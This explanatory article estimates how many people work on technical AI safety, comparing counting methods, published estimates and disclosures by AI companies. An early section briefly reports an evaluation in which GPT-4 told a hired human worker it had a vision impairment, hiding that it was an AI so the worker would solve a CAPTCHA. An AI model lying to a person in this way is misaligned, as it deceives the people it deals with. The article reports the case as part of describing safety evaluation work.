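# How many people work on technical AI safety, and what they did before

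## Who counts as a technical AI safety researcher

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work whose purpose is to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Much of it responds to the worry that systems more capable than today's might pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that the makers might fail to notice in time or be unable to stop them. The field also covers the misuse of AI by criminals or governments. No professional body keeps a register of these researchers, so any count is an estimate. Published estimates of how many worked full-time in 2022 ran from about 100 to about 300. Some of that spread probably reflects how carefully each author looked, and some of it reflects whom each chose to include.

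### The work and where people do it

Technical AI safety work ranges from experiment to theory, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Experimenters work directly with existing models. In interpretability, they study what happens inside a trained system and try to explain in human terms why it produces its outputs. In evaluations, they put a model in a test environment and record what it can do and what it tends to do. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, also from 80,000 Hours, describes a well-known test by METR, a nonprofit that checks models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Theorists look for mathematical properties that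 a safe learning system ought to have, and then for ways to build systems with those properties or to check whether a given system has them.

Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems more capable. It draws on the same skills as safety research and often the same code, and some results serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. This makes models better behaved but also better products, so 80,000 Hours acknowledges that safety researchers who improve the method may be speeding up AI in general. People in the field disagree about exactly where to draw the line between safety and capabilities research.

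AI policy is easier to distinguish from technical safety research. People in policy write or argue for rules, such as auditing standards, liability law or controls on access to computing hardware. But some problems belong to both fields. A reliable way to switch off a dangerous system could come from laboratory research or from planning by governments and companies, so the person working on it might be called a technical researcher or a policy researcher.

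Technical safety researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and in university groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere. Some work for governments, for instance at the UK AI Security Institute, and a few work independently.

### Why anyone counts them

Most of the interest in the number of researchers comes from the argument that one extra person is likely to add more when fewer people already work on a problem. Effective altruists and some funders call this lack of existing work neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* expresses the good that one more person does as the product of three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve.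 Neglectedness is how little effort goes into the problem now, which a headcount helps measure.

Newcomers can be expected to contribute more in a small field because people take the best opportunities first, leaving less valuable ones for later arrivals. 80,000 Hours thinks these diminishing returns are most likely logarithmic. If so, total progress grows with the logarithm of N, the number of people at work, and one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/N. Somebody who joins a field of 300 then adds twice as much as somebody who joins when it has 600. The framework subtracts two points for every tenfold increase in full-time staff, so a problem with 100 staff scores 8, one with 1,000 scores 6 and one with 10,000 scores 4.

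80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase while a field is very small, and that low numbers are a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. Few people will work on a problem that nobody knows how to approach, for example. Diminishing returns within AI safety imply that its thousandth researcher adds less than its hundredth, other things equal, but not that the thousandth adds more than the ten-thousandth malaria researcher, because a person may be able to achieve far more on one problem than on the other. In the framework, the other two factors cover that difference. They are much harder to estimate than a headcount, and people tend to quote the headcount without them.

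Recruiters and funders quote the headcount. The 80,000 Hours careers guide says that only around 300 people worked on technical approaches in 2022, and calls the field highly neglected. The organisation's page on power-seeking AI also gives about 300 for 2022, but counts everyone working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, including people in policy. Readers of both pages could easily mistake the two groups for one. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of the field, makes a similar argument about money. It estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. The headcount is also used as a criticism. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might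 fit on one transatlantic flight. A low figure helps a careers adviser attract applicants, a funder bring in other donors, and a columnist create a striking image. That doesn't show the figure is wrong, but it is a reason to ask how it was counted.

### What a counter has to decide

A headcount is the number of people who fit a definition on a given date. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the working time of one full-time person, so two half-time researchers count as two heads and one FTE. National statisticians have long-standing conventions for both, set out in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research and development statistics. They calculate a person's FTE by dividing the hours the person actually spends on research in a period, usually a year, by the hours people conventionally work in that period. No one can count as more than one FTE, and the manual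 leaves out people who spend less than a tenth of their year on research. UNESCO's *Goal 9* notes use the same definition to calculate how many researchers each country has per million inhabitants.

Estimates of the AI safety field are far less formal, but two early ones had written rules. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese says that he counts only full-time researchers, but explains that he wants to measure research capacity, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. His unit is therefore the full-time equivalent (FTE). 80,000 Hours also used FTEs when it revised its own estimate at the end of 2022, and tried to include only time spent on relevant work.

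McAleese defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He excludes nearer problems such as biased systems and the safety of self-driving cars. 80,000 Hours drew the same boundary, and left out work on other AI harms even where it might indirectly help reduce existential risk. Others in the field use a much broader definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divided "technical AI safety research" into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It placed research on strengthening society's infrastructure under control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resilience a fourth area, which covers hardening society and responding to incidents, and the corresponding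 sentence has "AI safety research" without the word "technical". That scheme now clearly includes someone who studies how hospitals or power grids could withstand an AI-related failure, whom McAleese's technical total would leave out.

Definitions also differ in which jobs they include. McAleese uses "researcher" for research scientists, research engineers and research analysts, but he also calls it a generic term for anyone working on AI safety, which taken literally would include accountants. He counts governance, policy and work about the field itself, such as his own post, in a separate non-technical total. 80,000 Hours included engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on safety. It excluded machine learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. It estimated support staff separately and, with great uncertainty,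 thought there might be twice as many of them as direct workers. The OECD manual classifies people by the tasks they perform, not by job title or degree. It counts a manager who plans the scientific work as a researcher, and excludes canteen and security staff from research personnel altogether.

Comparisons with other fields easily go wrong when they count different kinds of staff. To show how small AI safety is, 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has about 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That figure includes all staff, but somewhat over 1,000 are scientists, according to a note on the same page, and their number is a better comparison for a count of researchers alone.

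The two sets of rules differ most on trainees. Training fellowships are programmes of weeks or months in which newcomers do supervised safety research, often with a stipend, and doctoral students may spend years on a safety topic before they get a job. 80,000 Hours excluded people who were still building skills for a later role, while McAleese included many of them. The largest category in his technical table is "Other", with 80 of the 277 people. It covers people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, and did not belong to any organisation he had already listed. They include independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students. Whether a trainee counted therefore depended partly on whether they had posted there. The OECD convention treats doctoral students engaged in research as researchers. There is a good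 case for that, since a thesis is original research and much published science comes from students, but the case for including someone three weeks into a fellowship is weaker.

Finally, a counter can accept people's own descriptions of whether their work is about safety, or judge the work on its content. Using people's own descriptions is quicker, and two counters should get similar answers, but they will miss a good deal of relevant work. 80,000 Hours points out that much relevant research, especially in universities, doesn't mention existential risk, including work on interpretability, inputs designed to fool a model, and hidden flaws planted during training. Judging by content includes these researchers, but the total then depends on the counter's views about what will turn out to help, on which the field disagrees strongly. The 80,000 Hours framework usually scores only direct effort,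 meaning effort by people who consciously aim at the problem, and then lowers the solvability score where others are already making progress indirectly. This is a consistent defence of the narrower count, provided someone actually lowers the solvability score.

### Six people, three totals

An invented case shows how much these decisions matter. On 1 March six people are at work:

- A scientist at an AI company tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. She works full-time and says her aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe.
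- An interpretability researcher at a nonprofit has the same aim. He spends half the week on research and the other half teaching statistics.
- A fellow is halfway through a full-time, three-month programme, on a stipend, with a supervised project on monitoring AI agents for signs of a takeover attempt.
- A doctoral student in robustness studies why tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. Her thesis does not mention existential risk.
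- An engineer at an AI company builds content filters, which block spam and harassment and also requests for help with weapons.
- An operations manager at a safety nonprofit runs the payroll and the office.

A narrow definition includes only people in full-time research posts whose stated aim is to reduce existential risk, and excludes trainees. A middle definition adds part-time researchers and research trainees with the same stated aim. A broad definition includes anyone, including support staff, whose job helps to prevent serious harm from AI in the judgement of the person counting.

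| Person | FTE on 1 March | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist testing for deception | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Half-time interpretability researcher | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Fellow on a three-month stipend | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Doctoral student in robustness | 1.0 | no | no | yes |
| Engineer building content filters | 1.0 | no | no | yes |
| Operations manager | 1.0 | no | no | yes |
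| **Headcount** | | **1** | **3** | **6** |
| **FTE** | | **1.0** | **2.5** | **5.5** |

The total rises sixfold in headcount and 5.5-fold in FTEs, though nobody changes jobs. It also depends on the period measured. If the fellow does no other safety work that year, their three months average out to 0.25 FTE, and the middle total falls from 2.5 to 1.75. If the programme fills the same place four times a year, counting everyone who passed through gives four people for one position. This is one reason the OECD manual prefers a headcount on a fixed date.

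The two published sets of rules also give different totals for these six people, although both count only work on existential risk. McAleese would probably count 2.5: the scientist, half of the interpretability researcher, and the fellow, if the fellow had posted on the Alignment Forum. 80,000 Hours' rules exclude the fellow as a trainee, leaving 1.5, plus perhaps a fraction for the hours the engineer spends on weapons requests. The operations manager would go into the separate estimate of support roles. Including the fellow makes the first total two-thirds larger than the second.

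Using the broad headcount instead of the narrow one cuts a newcomer's estimated value to a sixth under the neglectedness argument, a drop of about 1.6 points in 80,000 Hours' scoring system. But the broad count also covers a bigger problem, which includes harassment and fragile image classifiers as well as extinction and so should score higher on scale. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Counting every serious harm from AI but only the people who say they work on extinction makes the field look more neglected than it is.

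## Estimates built from lists of organisations

Nearly every published figure for the size of the field is either a guess or an organisation-based count, made by listing the organisations that do technical AI safety research, guessing how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on it at each, and adding up the results. Stephen McAleese did this in 2022 and again in September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In between, 80,000 Hours combined his first count with two other estimates. The older figures are rougher, and one comes from a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours.

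| Date | Figure | Whom it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | AI safety researchers | Todd, looking back in 2022 |
| 2018 or 2020 | about 50 | full-time technical researchers | a Vox article |
| 2021 | under 100 | full-time technical alignment researchers | a presentation |
| 2022 | about 100 | AI safety researchers | Todd: ten groups of ten |
| 2022 | 277 (range 99 to 558) | technical FTEs | McAleese: organisations plus forum authors |
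| January 2023 | about 300 | technical FTEs | 80,000 Hours: three estimates combined |
| September 2025 | 604 | technical FTEs | McAleese: organisations only |
| February 2026 | "a few thousand" | everyone working on major AI risks | 80,000 Hours: judgement |

### Guesses up to 2022

McAleese collected the early figures in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, but few of them can be traced to a calculation. Todd wrote his 2022 thread in response to the idea that AI safety already had enough people. He estimated that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. He later commented on McAleese's post that the thread was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. He now preferred an estimate of 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.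 A year of hiring probably explains only part of the increase.

The figure of about 50 people may not describe 2020, the year McAleese gives for it. He credits a Vox article, and the EA Handbook (2020) links to one under the title *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. That article's web address contains the date 21 December 2018, so if it is McAleese's source, the figure may describe the field two years earlier than he says. His figure for 2021, fewer than 100 people working full-time on technical alignment, comes from a presentation, and he reports only its conclusion.

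Two forum posts from 2022 gave estimates of 100 to 200 people and about 150. McAleese also cites a figure of 450 people working on AI safety in 2021, out of roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" effective altruists. That is more than four times the presentation's upper limit for the same year. The 450 presumably include people in policy, support and community work, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but plotting them on one graph would falsely suggest a sharp rise or fall.

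Most of these guesses fall within a factor of two or three of 100. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because people who write about the size of a small field tend to have read each other's work. McAleese calls 100 the generally accepted order of magnitude, and he kept "around 100" as a conservative estimate even after his own count came out near 300.

### How McAleese counted in 2022

His technical table has 22 rows, 21 of them organisations or research groups. He looked for the number of technical FTEs in each, and ranked his sources from most to least trusted: a web page listing the organisation's researchers, someone who worked there, publications, and LinkedIn's employee count.

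McAleese relied on publications most for the large companies, which seldom list their safety staff. For DeepMind, he collected the papers that the company had tagged as safety research and counted the distinct authors. For OpenAI, he first had to decide by hand which publications were about safety. Counting authors can overstate the number of staff by including outside collaborators and people who helped with a single paper, and understate it by leaving out staff whose work never appears in public.

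He then turned this evidence into a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating. His best guess for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, was 25, with bounds of 5 and 50. His best guess for Anthropic was 15, with bounds of 5 and 40, and it was the only estimate in the technical table that he rated "low" confidence.

The last step was to find people outside the listed organisations without counting anyone twice. McAleese's first version had a row for people who posted on the Alignment Forum. A reader pointed out that most of them were not independent, and that four or five of the most prominent that year already belonged to organisations McAleese might count elsewhere. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about the past six months and replaced the row with an "Other" category, estimated at 80 people. This category makes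 up 29% of the total and has the widest bounds in the table, 15 to 150.

Readers' comments also led McAleese to cut his estimates for CHAI from 30 to 25 and for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, from 15 to 10. In his separate non-technical table, he had put Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, at 10 people. One reader had heard that it had about three FTEs, another thought at least five, and he settled on four. The first reader also suggested enough corrections to lower the non-technical total from 93 to about 55. McAleese accepted some of them, made changes of his own, and published 86. He and his readers had different information, and they also disagreed about which staff at a broad policy institute work on AI safety.

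McAleese's counts of technical researchers are close to other people's for small groups with a staff page, but not for OpenAI. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey of research groups, lists 11 research staff at MIRI, where McAleese has 10. It lists nine doctoral students and postdocs in Jacob Steinhardt's university group, where McAleese has eight researchers, and four leaders and perhaps five engineers at the Fund for Alignment Research, where McAleese has 10. For OpenAI, it lists 30 alignment researchers and McAleese has 20, while *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, counts about seven on the company's scalable alignment team. Anyone counting researchers at a large company must first decide which teams to include, and that choice can change the answer by a factor of four.

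McAleese labels the bounds of each row as a 95% confidence interval and adds them up to get the range of 99 to 558 for the total. For the true total to be as low as 99, every row would have to be at its lower bound at the same time. If the errors in different rows were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would be narrower. The usual rule for unrelated errors is to square the distance from each row's estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of roughly 205 to 375.

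The errors are related, though, because one person set all the rows using one idea of what counts as safety research. If that idea was too generous, it raised many of them together. McAleese's bounds therefore justify a range somewhere between the narrow one and the wide one. Neither range allows for organisations he didn't find, and he noted that the true figures could be higher for that reason.

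McAleese rounded 277 to 300, and people repeat the rounded number. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* used it within months, calling it plausible "if we’re counting generously".

### Three estimates and a geometric mean

80,000 Hours' figure of 300 for 2022 included people in policy, and about two-thirds of the 300, or around 200, did technical research. On 19 December 2022 it revised the total to 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and put three-quarters of them in technical research, which implies about 300 technical researchers. 80,000 Hours said the revision was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. The earlier estimate had taken three or four hours to make, and the new one took about two days.

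The revision combined three estimates of technical FTEs:

| Source of the estimate | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 76 to 536 |
| Organisations plus a share of academic research | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's 2022 table, slightly rearranged | 267 | 110 to 552 |

AI Watch is a website that Issa Rice develops to track people and organisations in the AI safety community. 80,000 Hours looked up how many staff and researchers it listed for each organisation, in total and in 2022, and judged from those figures how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk. Rice explains that a listing mostly shows that a person or organisation is associated with the community and claims to work on safety; the database was never meant as a census. At its last update, in June 2024, the site held 9,061 positions, of which 8,928 had no subject label and only 49 were labelled "technical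 research". It gave no end date for 6,172 positions, so users often can't tell who has left.

AI Watch lists 363 people under OpenAI, far more than anyone's estimate of its safety staff. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, appears under ten organisations, and Stephen Hawking appears under two. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post could not find several active researchers in the database, or organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours warned that its AI Watch estimate could be too low because of missing organisations, or too high because of duplicates and people who had left the field.

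To combine the three means, 80,000 Hours took their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) = (30,352,560)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The same calculation for AI governance, from means of 151, 100 and 81, gives about 107 people. Adding the 312 in technical safety makes 419, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 400. The three-quarters figure comes from the technical share of that total, which is 74%.

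The ordinary average of the technical figures is 348. Estimates of 100 and 400 show how an ordinary average differs from a geometric mean. Their ordinary average is 250, which is 2.5 times the low estimate, while the high estimate is only 1.6 times the average. Their geometric mean is 200, a factor of two from each. The geometric mean suits estimates that are as likely to be half the true figure as double it. 80,000 Hours assumed errors of this kind when it combined the confidence ranges, treating the estimates as roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The geometric mean also reduces the effect of a single high figure, in this case the 580, which came from the only estimate that added a share of academic research.

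The three estimates are not independent, so averaging them does not remove the errors they share. The AI Watch estimate and McAleese's table both start from lists of much the same organisations, and the estimate with academics adds universities to another such list. A research group that nobody in the community had heard of would be missing from every list. 80,000 Hours also applied its own definition to all three estimates and moved some of McAleese's organisations between categories so that his table matched the other two. If that definition was too narrow, all three estimates were too low.

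Under the lognormal assumption, the middles of the three technical ranges are about 202, 481 and 246, with a geometric mean of 288. The combined 90% range would run from about 155 to 535 if the three errors were unrelated, and from about 100 to 820 if they always went in the same direction. The degree of overlap is unknown but clearly large, so the wider range is safer to use. Its top is about eight times its bottom, compared with seven times for AI Watch alone and five times for McAleese's table alone.

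80,000 Hours also used AI Watch for its separate estimate of support staff. It took the ratio of support staff to researchers at organisations with enough data and applied it to the whole field. The mean was 770 FTEs, but the 90% range was 2 to 2,357, which is so wide that the data can barely answer the question.

### Auditing the 2025 table

For the update, McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web research tool. He also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a large training fellowship. He then visited the organisations' websites himself, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. This time he published no upper or lower bounds. Of the 66 rows for active organisations, 20 have estimates of exactly 5 or 10, as one would expect of guesses.

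The first version of the table listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and research projects, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers at its events. McAleese replied that the duplicate was a mistake and that he would remove it. The current table has one row for Apart, with 30 FTEs.

The 69 rows of the current table add up to 629 FTEs. Three rows have a closing date of 2024: MIRI (10 FTEs), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10) and a New York University group (5). MIRI still exists, but McAleese lists it among the non-technical organisations from 2024 onwards. Excluding these 25 FTEs leaves 604 active in 2025, the figure he now gives. He gave 620 in the first version.

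Some small errors remain. The line under the table still shows 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, left over from the first version, which is 41 FTEs above the active total. The 645 was itself wrong, because the rows of the first version add up to 649. McAleese's text gives 67 active organisations, while the table has 66. None of this matters much next to the uncertainty in the guesses. Apart's row alone went from a combined 50 to 30, a bigger change than all the addition errors together.

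The most questionable inclusions are organisations that mainly train or house other people's researchers. McAleese counts 20 FTEs at MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety (LISA). Constellation runs a shared workspace and fellowships in Berkeley, and LISA does similar work. He does not say whether these 48 are employees, fellows or a mixture. If they are employees, many recruit participants, manage projects or run an office, which is support work under most definitions. Fellows do research, but 80,000 Hours would have excluded them as trainees. Some tenants of a shared office are also counted under their own employer.

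The list has also become broader. In 2022 McAleese counted only work to reduce existential risk. In 2025 he told a reader that the technical organisations cover misuse as well as misalignment, and the table has a new category for AI security, with five organisations and 21 FTEs in total. A sensible definition of the field may well include their work, but adding them raises the total even if nobody has changed jobs. The count may also include employees of safety organisations who don't do safety research, especially in rows where he may have worked from a list of the whole staff.

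Other errors make the total too low. The 2025 table has no "Other" row, so it leaves out nearly all independent researchers, as well as students and trainees who belong to no listed group. Only two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have their own rows. Without "Other", the 2022 total was 197, which is the better figure to compare with 604. People with closer knowledge also said that some rows were too small. A researcher at CHAI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table, and a reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30.

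The corrections that come with a number can be added up:

| Change to the 2025 total | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Active FTEs as McAleese gives them | | 604 |
| Remove MATS, Constellation and LISA | −48 | 556 |
| Raise CHAI from 10 to 18 | +8 | 564 |
| Raise Google DeepMind from 30 to 40 | +10 | 574 |
| Restore the "Other" row at its 2022 size | +80 | 654 |

The net effect is an increase of about 8%, which suggests that the known errors together don't invalidate the figure of about 600 for people at recognised safety groups. The adjusted figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the number of independents may have changed a lot in three years and some of the 48 surely do research.

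Unmeasured errors could be larger. Readers named organisations that McAleese had never come across, and one noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call their work AI safety. Missing a few small groups has little effect on the total. The table contains 38 active groups with five FTEs or fewer, which together account for 128 FTEs. Finding 20 more of the same average size would add fewer than 70.

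The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire together account for 210 FTEs, over a third of the total. Correcting an undercount of safety staff at the big AI companies, or of university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, could therefore raise the total far more than adding more small nonprofits to the list.

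McAleese's figure of 604 is meant to be in full-time equivalents, but it is closer to a count of people on dedicated teams than to a measure of all the working time spent on safety. He says he includes teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and he concedes that many other staff at the companies may work on safety some of the time. He told another reader that his total would leave out someone who divides their week between safety and other language-model research. A count of full-time equivalents should include the part of that person's week spent on safety.

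One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 post estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if each update finds people who had already been working for years, the true number is probably 50 to 100% higher than the current total, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that a longer list of organisations explains part of the change, but he had also changed how he fills in past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size. The new method raises the 2016 figure even if he found nobody new, so the size of the revision is weak evidence of how many people he is missing now.

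### What "a few thousand" rests on

The largest recent figure comes from 80,000 Hours. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Zershaaneh Qureshi, February 2026) estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The organisation's profile of power-seeking AI gives the same figure for people who work on "major AI risks", and says not all of them focus on power-seeking systems.

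80,000 Hours starts from McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 FTEs, about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. It says this may be an undercount because the analysis "only includes organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on ‘AI safety.’" It then estimates a few thousand, without giving a list, range or calculation. If that means 3,000, McAleese missed about 1,900 people, more than he counted.

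The argument about branding is partly right. The CHAI researcher who corrected his own centre's row made the same point about universities, and McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. But the argument goes too far as a description of the list, because the technical table includes Google DeepMind, Meta and several professors' groups, none of which is a dedicated AI safety organisation.

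The non-technical half of the 1,100 also includes some overcounting. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI. He suspected the same of other broad institutes.

Part of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand must also come from the definition, since "major AI risks" covers more than the existential risk that 80,000 Hours counted in 2022. The new figure is 80,000 Hours' informed opinion, and the organisation would not be surprised by 2,000 or 4,000. The figure doesn't show that the field grew from 1,100 to several thousand in a few months, and it isn't an estimate of technical researchers. Technical staff make up about 55% of McAleese's total, and 55% of 3,000 would be about 1,650, but nobody has checked whether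 that share holds for the people missing from his lists.

No newer field-wide count with a published method seems to have appeared in 2026. Olson made a rough estimate in March, but only for AI companies. A review of AI safety hiring, based on everything its author could find in late April, still treated the 80,000 Hours estimate from January 2023 as the latest good one. It called for a reliable 2026 figure covering every type of institution.

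## Safety staff inside the large AI companies

McAleese's 2025 table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These 85 make up 14% of his total of 604. Six months later, a firm that searched public profiles found 373 safety staff at the same three companies and xAI, more than four times as many. The companies declined to give their own figures.

The large AI companies employ thousands of people and don't regularly disclose how many work on safety. Job titles are little help, because a "member of technical staff" may study how models deceive people or may work on making the next model faster. Safety work is also spread across teams. A research team may look for hidden aims in a model, while a product team builds filters against dangerous requests and a security team guards the model against theft.

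Part-time work makes safety staff harder to count. Suppose a company has 50 full-time safety researchers and 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. The engineers' safety work adds up to 100 full-time equivalents. The total is 50 if we count only full-time safety staff, 150 if we count working time, and 1,050 if we count everyone who does some safety work.

### What the companies disclose

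The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute made the most direct request for figures when it surveyed the companies for the index. It asked them to describe each team that works mainly on technical safety research, and to give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers.

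The question gave examples of relevant topics, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies were to count each person once, under that person's main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Full answers would have let readers choose a narrow or a broad definition of safety work. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number.

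| Company | Safety teams described | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams or projects | no figure |
| Anthropic | alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | no figure |
| Meta | a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment; an AI security team | no figure |
| Google DeepMind | no answer printed | no figure |
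| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

Z.ai said its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, including classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Some or all of those ten people might not count under a narrow definition of technical safety research.

A list of a company's safety teams is a poor guide to how many people work on safety. OpenAI's eight subteams or projects would add up to 24 safety researchers if each had three people, or 120 if each had 15. Either total is plausible for a company of its size, and the same person may work on several projects.

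xAI did not return the survey. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and recommended that the company build one. This finding is weaker than a staff count, since a company that discloses little could have safety researchers whom outsiders can't see. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had urged OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". An estimate of that loss had come from a former employee: according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, a former researcher said that nearly half the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

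Anthropic disclosed more about its workforce in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That article gives no separate number for safety staff, and neither does *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), which covers the amended filing.

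Rai reports that Anthropic said it increasingly uses its model Claude to run experiments and to automate evaluations and safety audits. In April 2026, the value of its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly spending on staff (excluding pay in shares) for the first time. If one researcher with Claude can now run the evaluations that once took three people, a team can run three times as many with no change in headcount.

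McAleese wanted his count to measure research capacity, but it will become a worse measure as models take over more of the work. Capabilities researchers use the same tools, however. If both groups gain equally, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers is still some indication of a company's priorities, even when neither number alone is a good measure of output.

Job advertisements are public, but they don't show how many safety staff the companies employ. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyses the vacancies at leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, with no separate figure for safety research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. A team with 20 open roles may be large and growing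 or may not exist yet, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

### The Glass.ai count

The figure of 373 comes from Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026, which Mint reprinted in full. When the companies declined to give her staffing figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees by the same estimate, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

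The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373, so the other three companies had 254 between them. McAleese's figures for Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 45, but the column doesn't give the number of the 254 who worked at each company, so neither figure can be compared with the Glass.ai count.

Olson says Glass.ai searched broadly to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. It looked for people who try to align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure, or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

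Some of these groups don't fit well with the description of the 373 as full-time safety workers. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders who may spend a few evenings on a company's software. They probably don't belong in the 11,000 either, so including them makes the safety share look larger than it is. Fellows may work full-time while their contracts last, but many definitions would exclude them as trainees. The column doesn't divide the 373 by type of work or contract, or explain how Glass.ai decided whether a member of technical staff worked on safety. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 373 are technical safety researchers.

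Glass.ai must also have missed researchers who have no public profile or who describe their work too vaguely for a search to identify it as safety. Olson acknowledges that the analysis probably misses relevant staff at each company and calls it a rough approximation.

Three of the companies told her the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". xAI did not reply.

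Anthropic raised two objections in its reply. Even if many employees spend part of their time on safety, 119 could still be a fair count of those who work only on safety. The remark about people's day jobs is more damaging to the estimate, because it means Glass.ai missed people it was trying to count. Anthropic could answer both objections by publishing the size of its safety teams and an estimate of the time other employees spend on safety.

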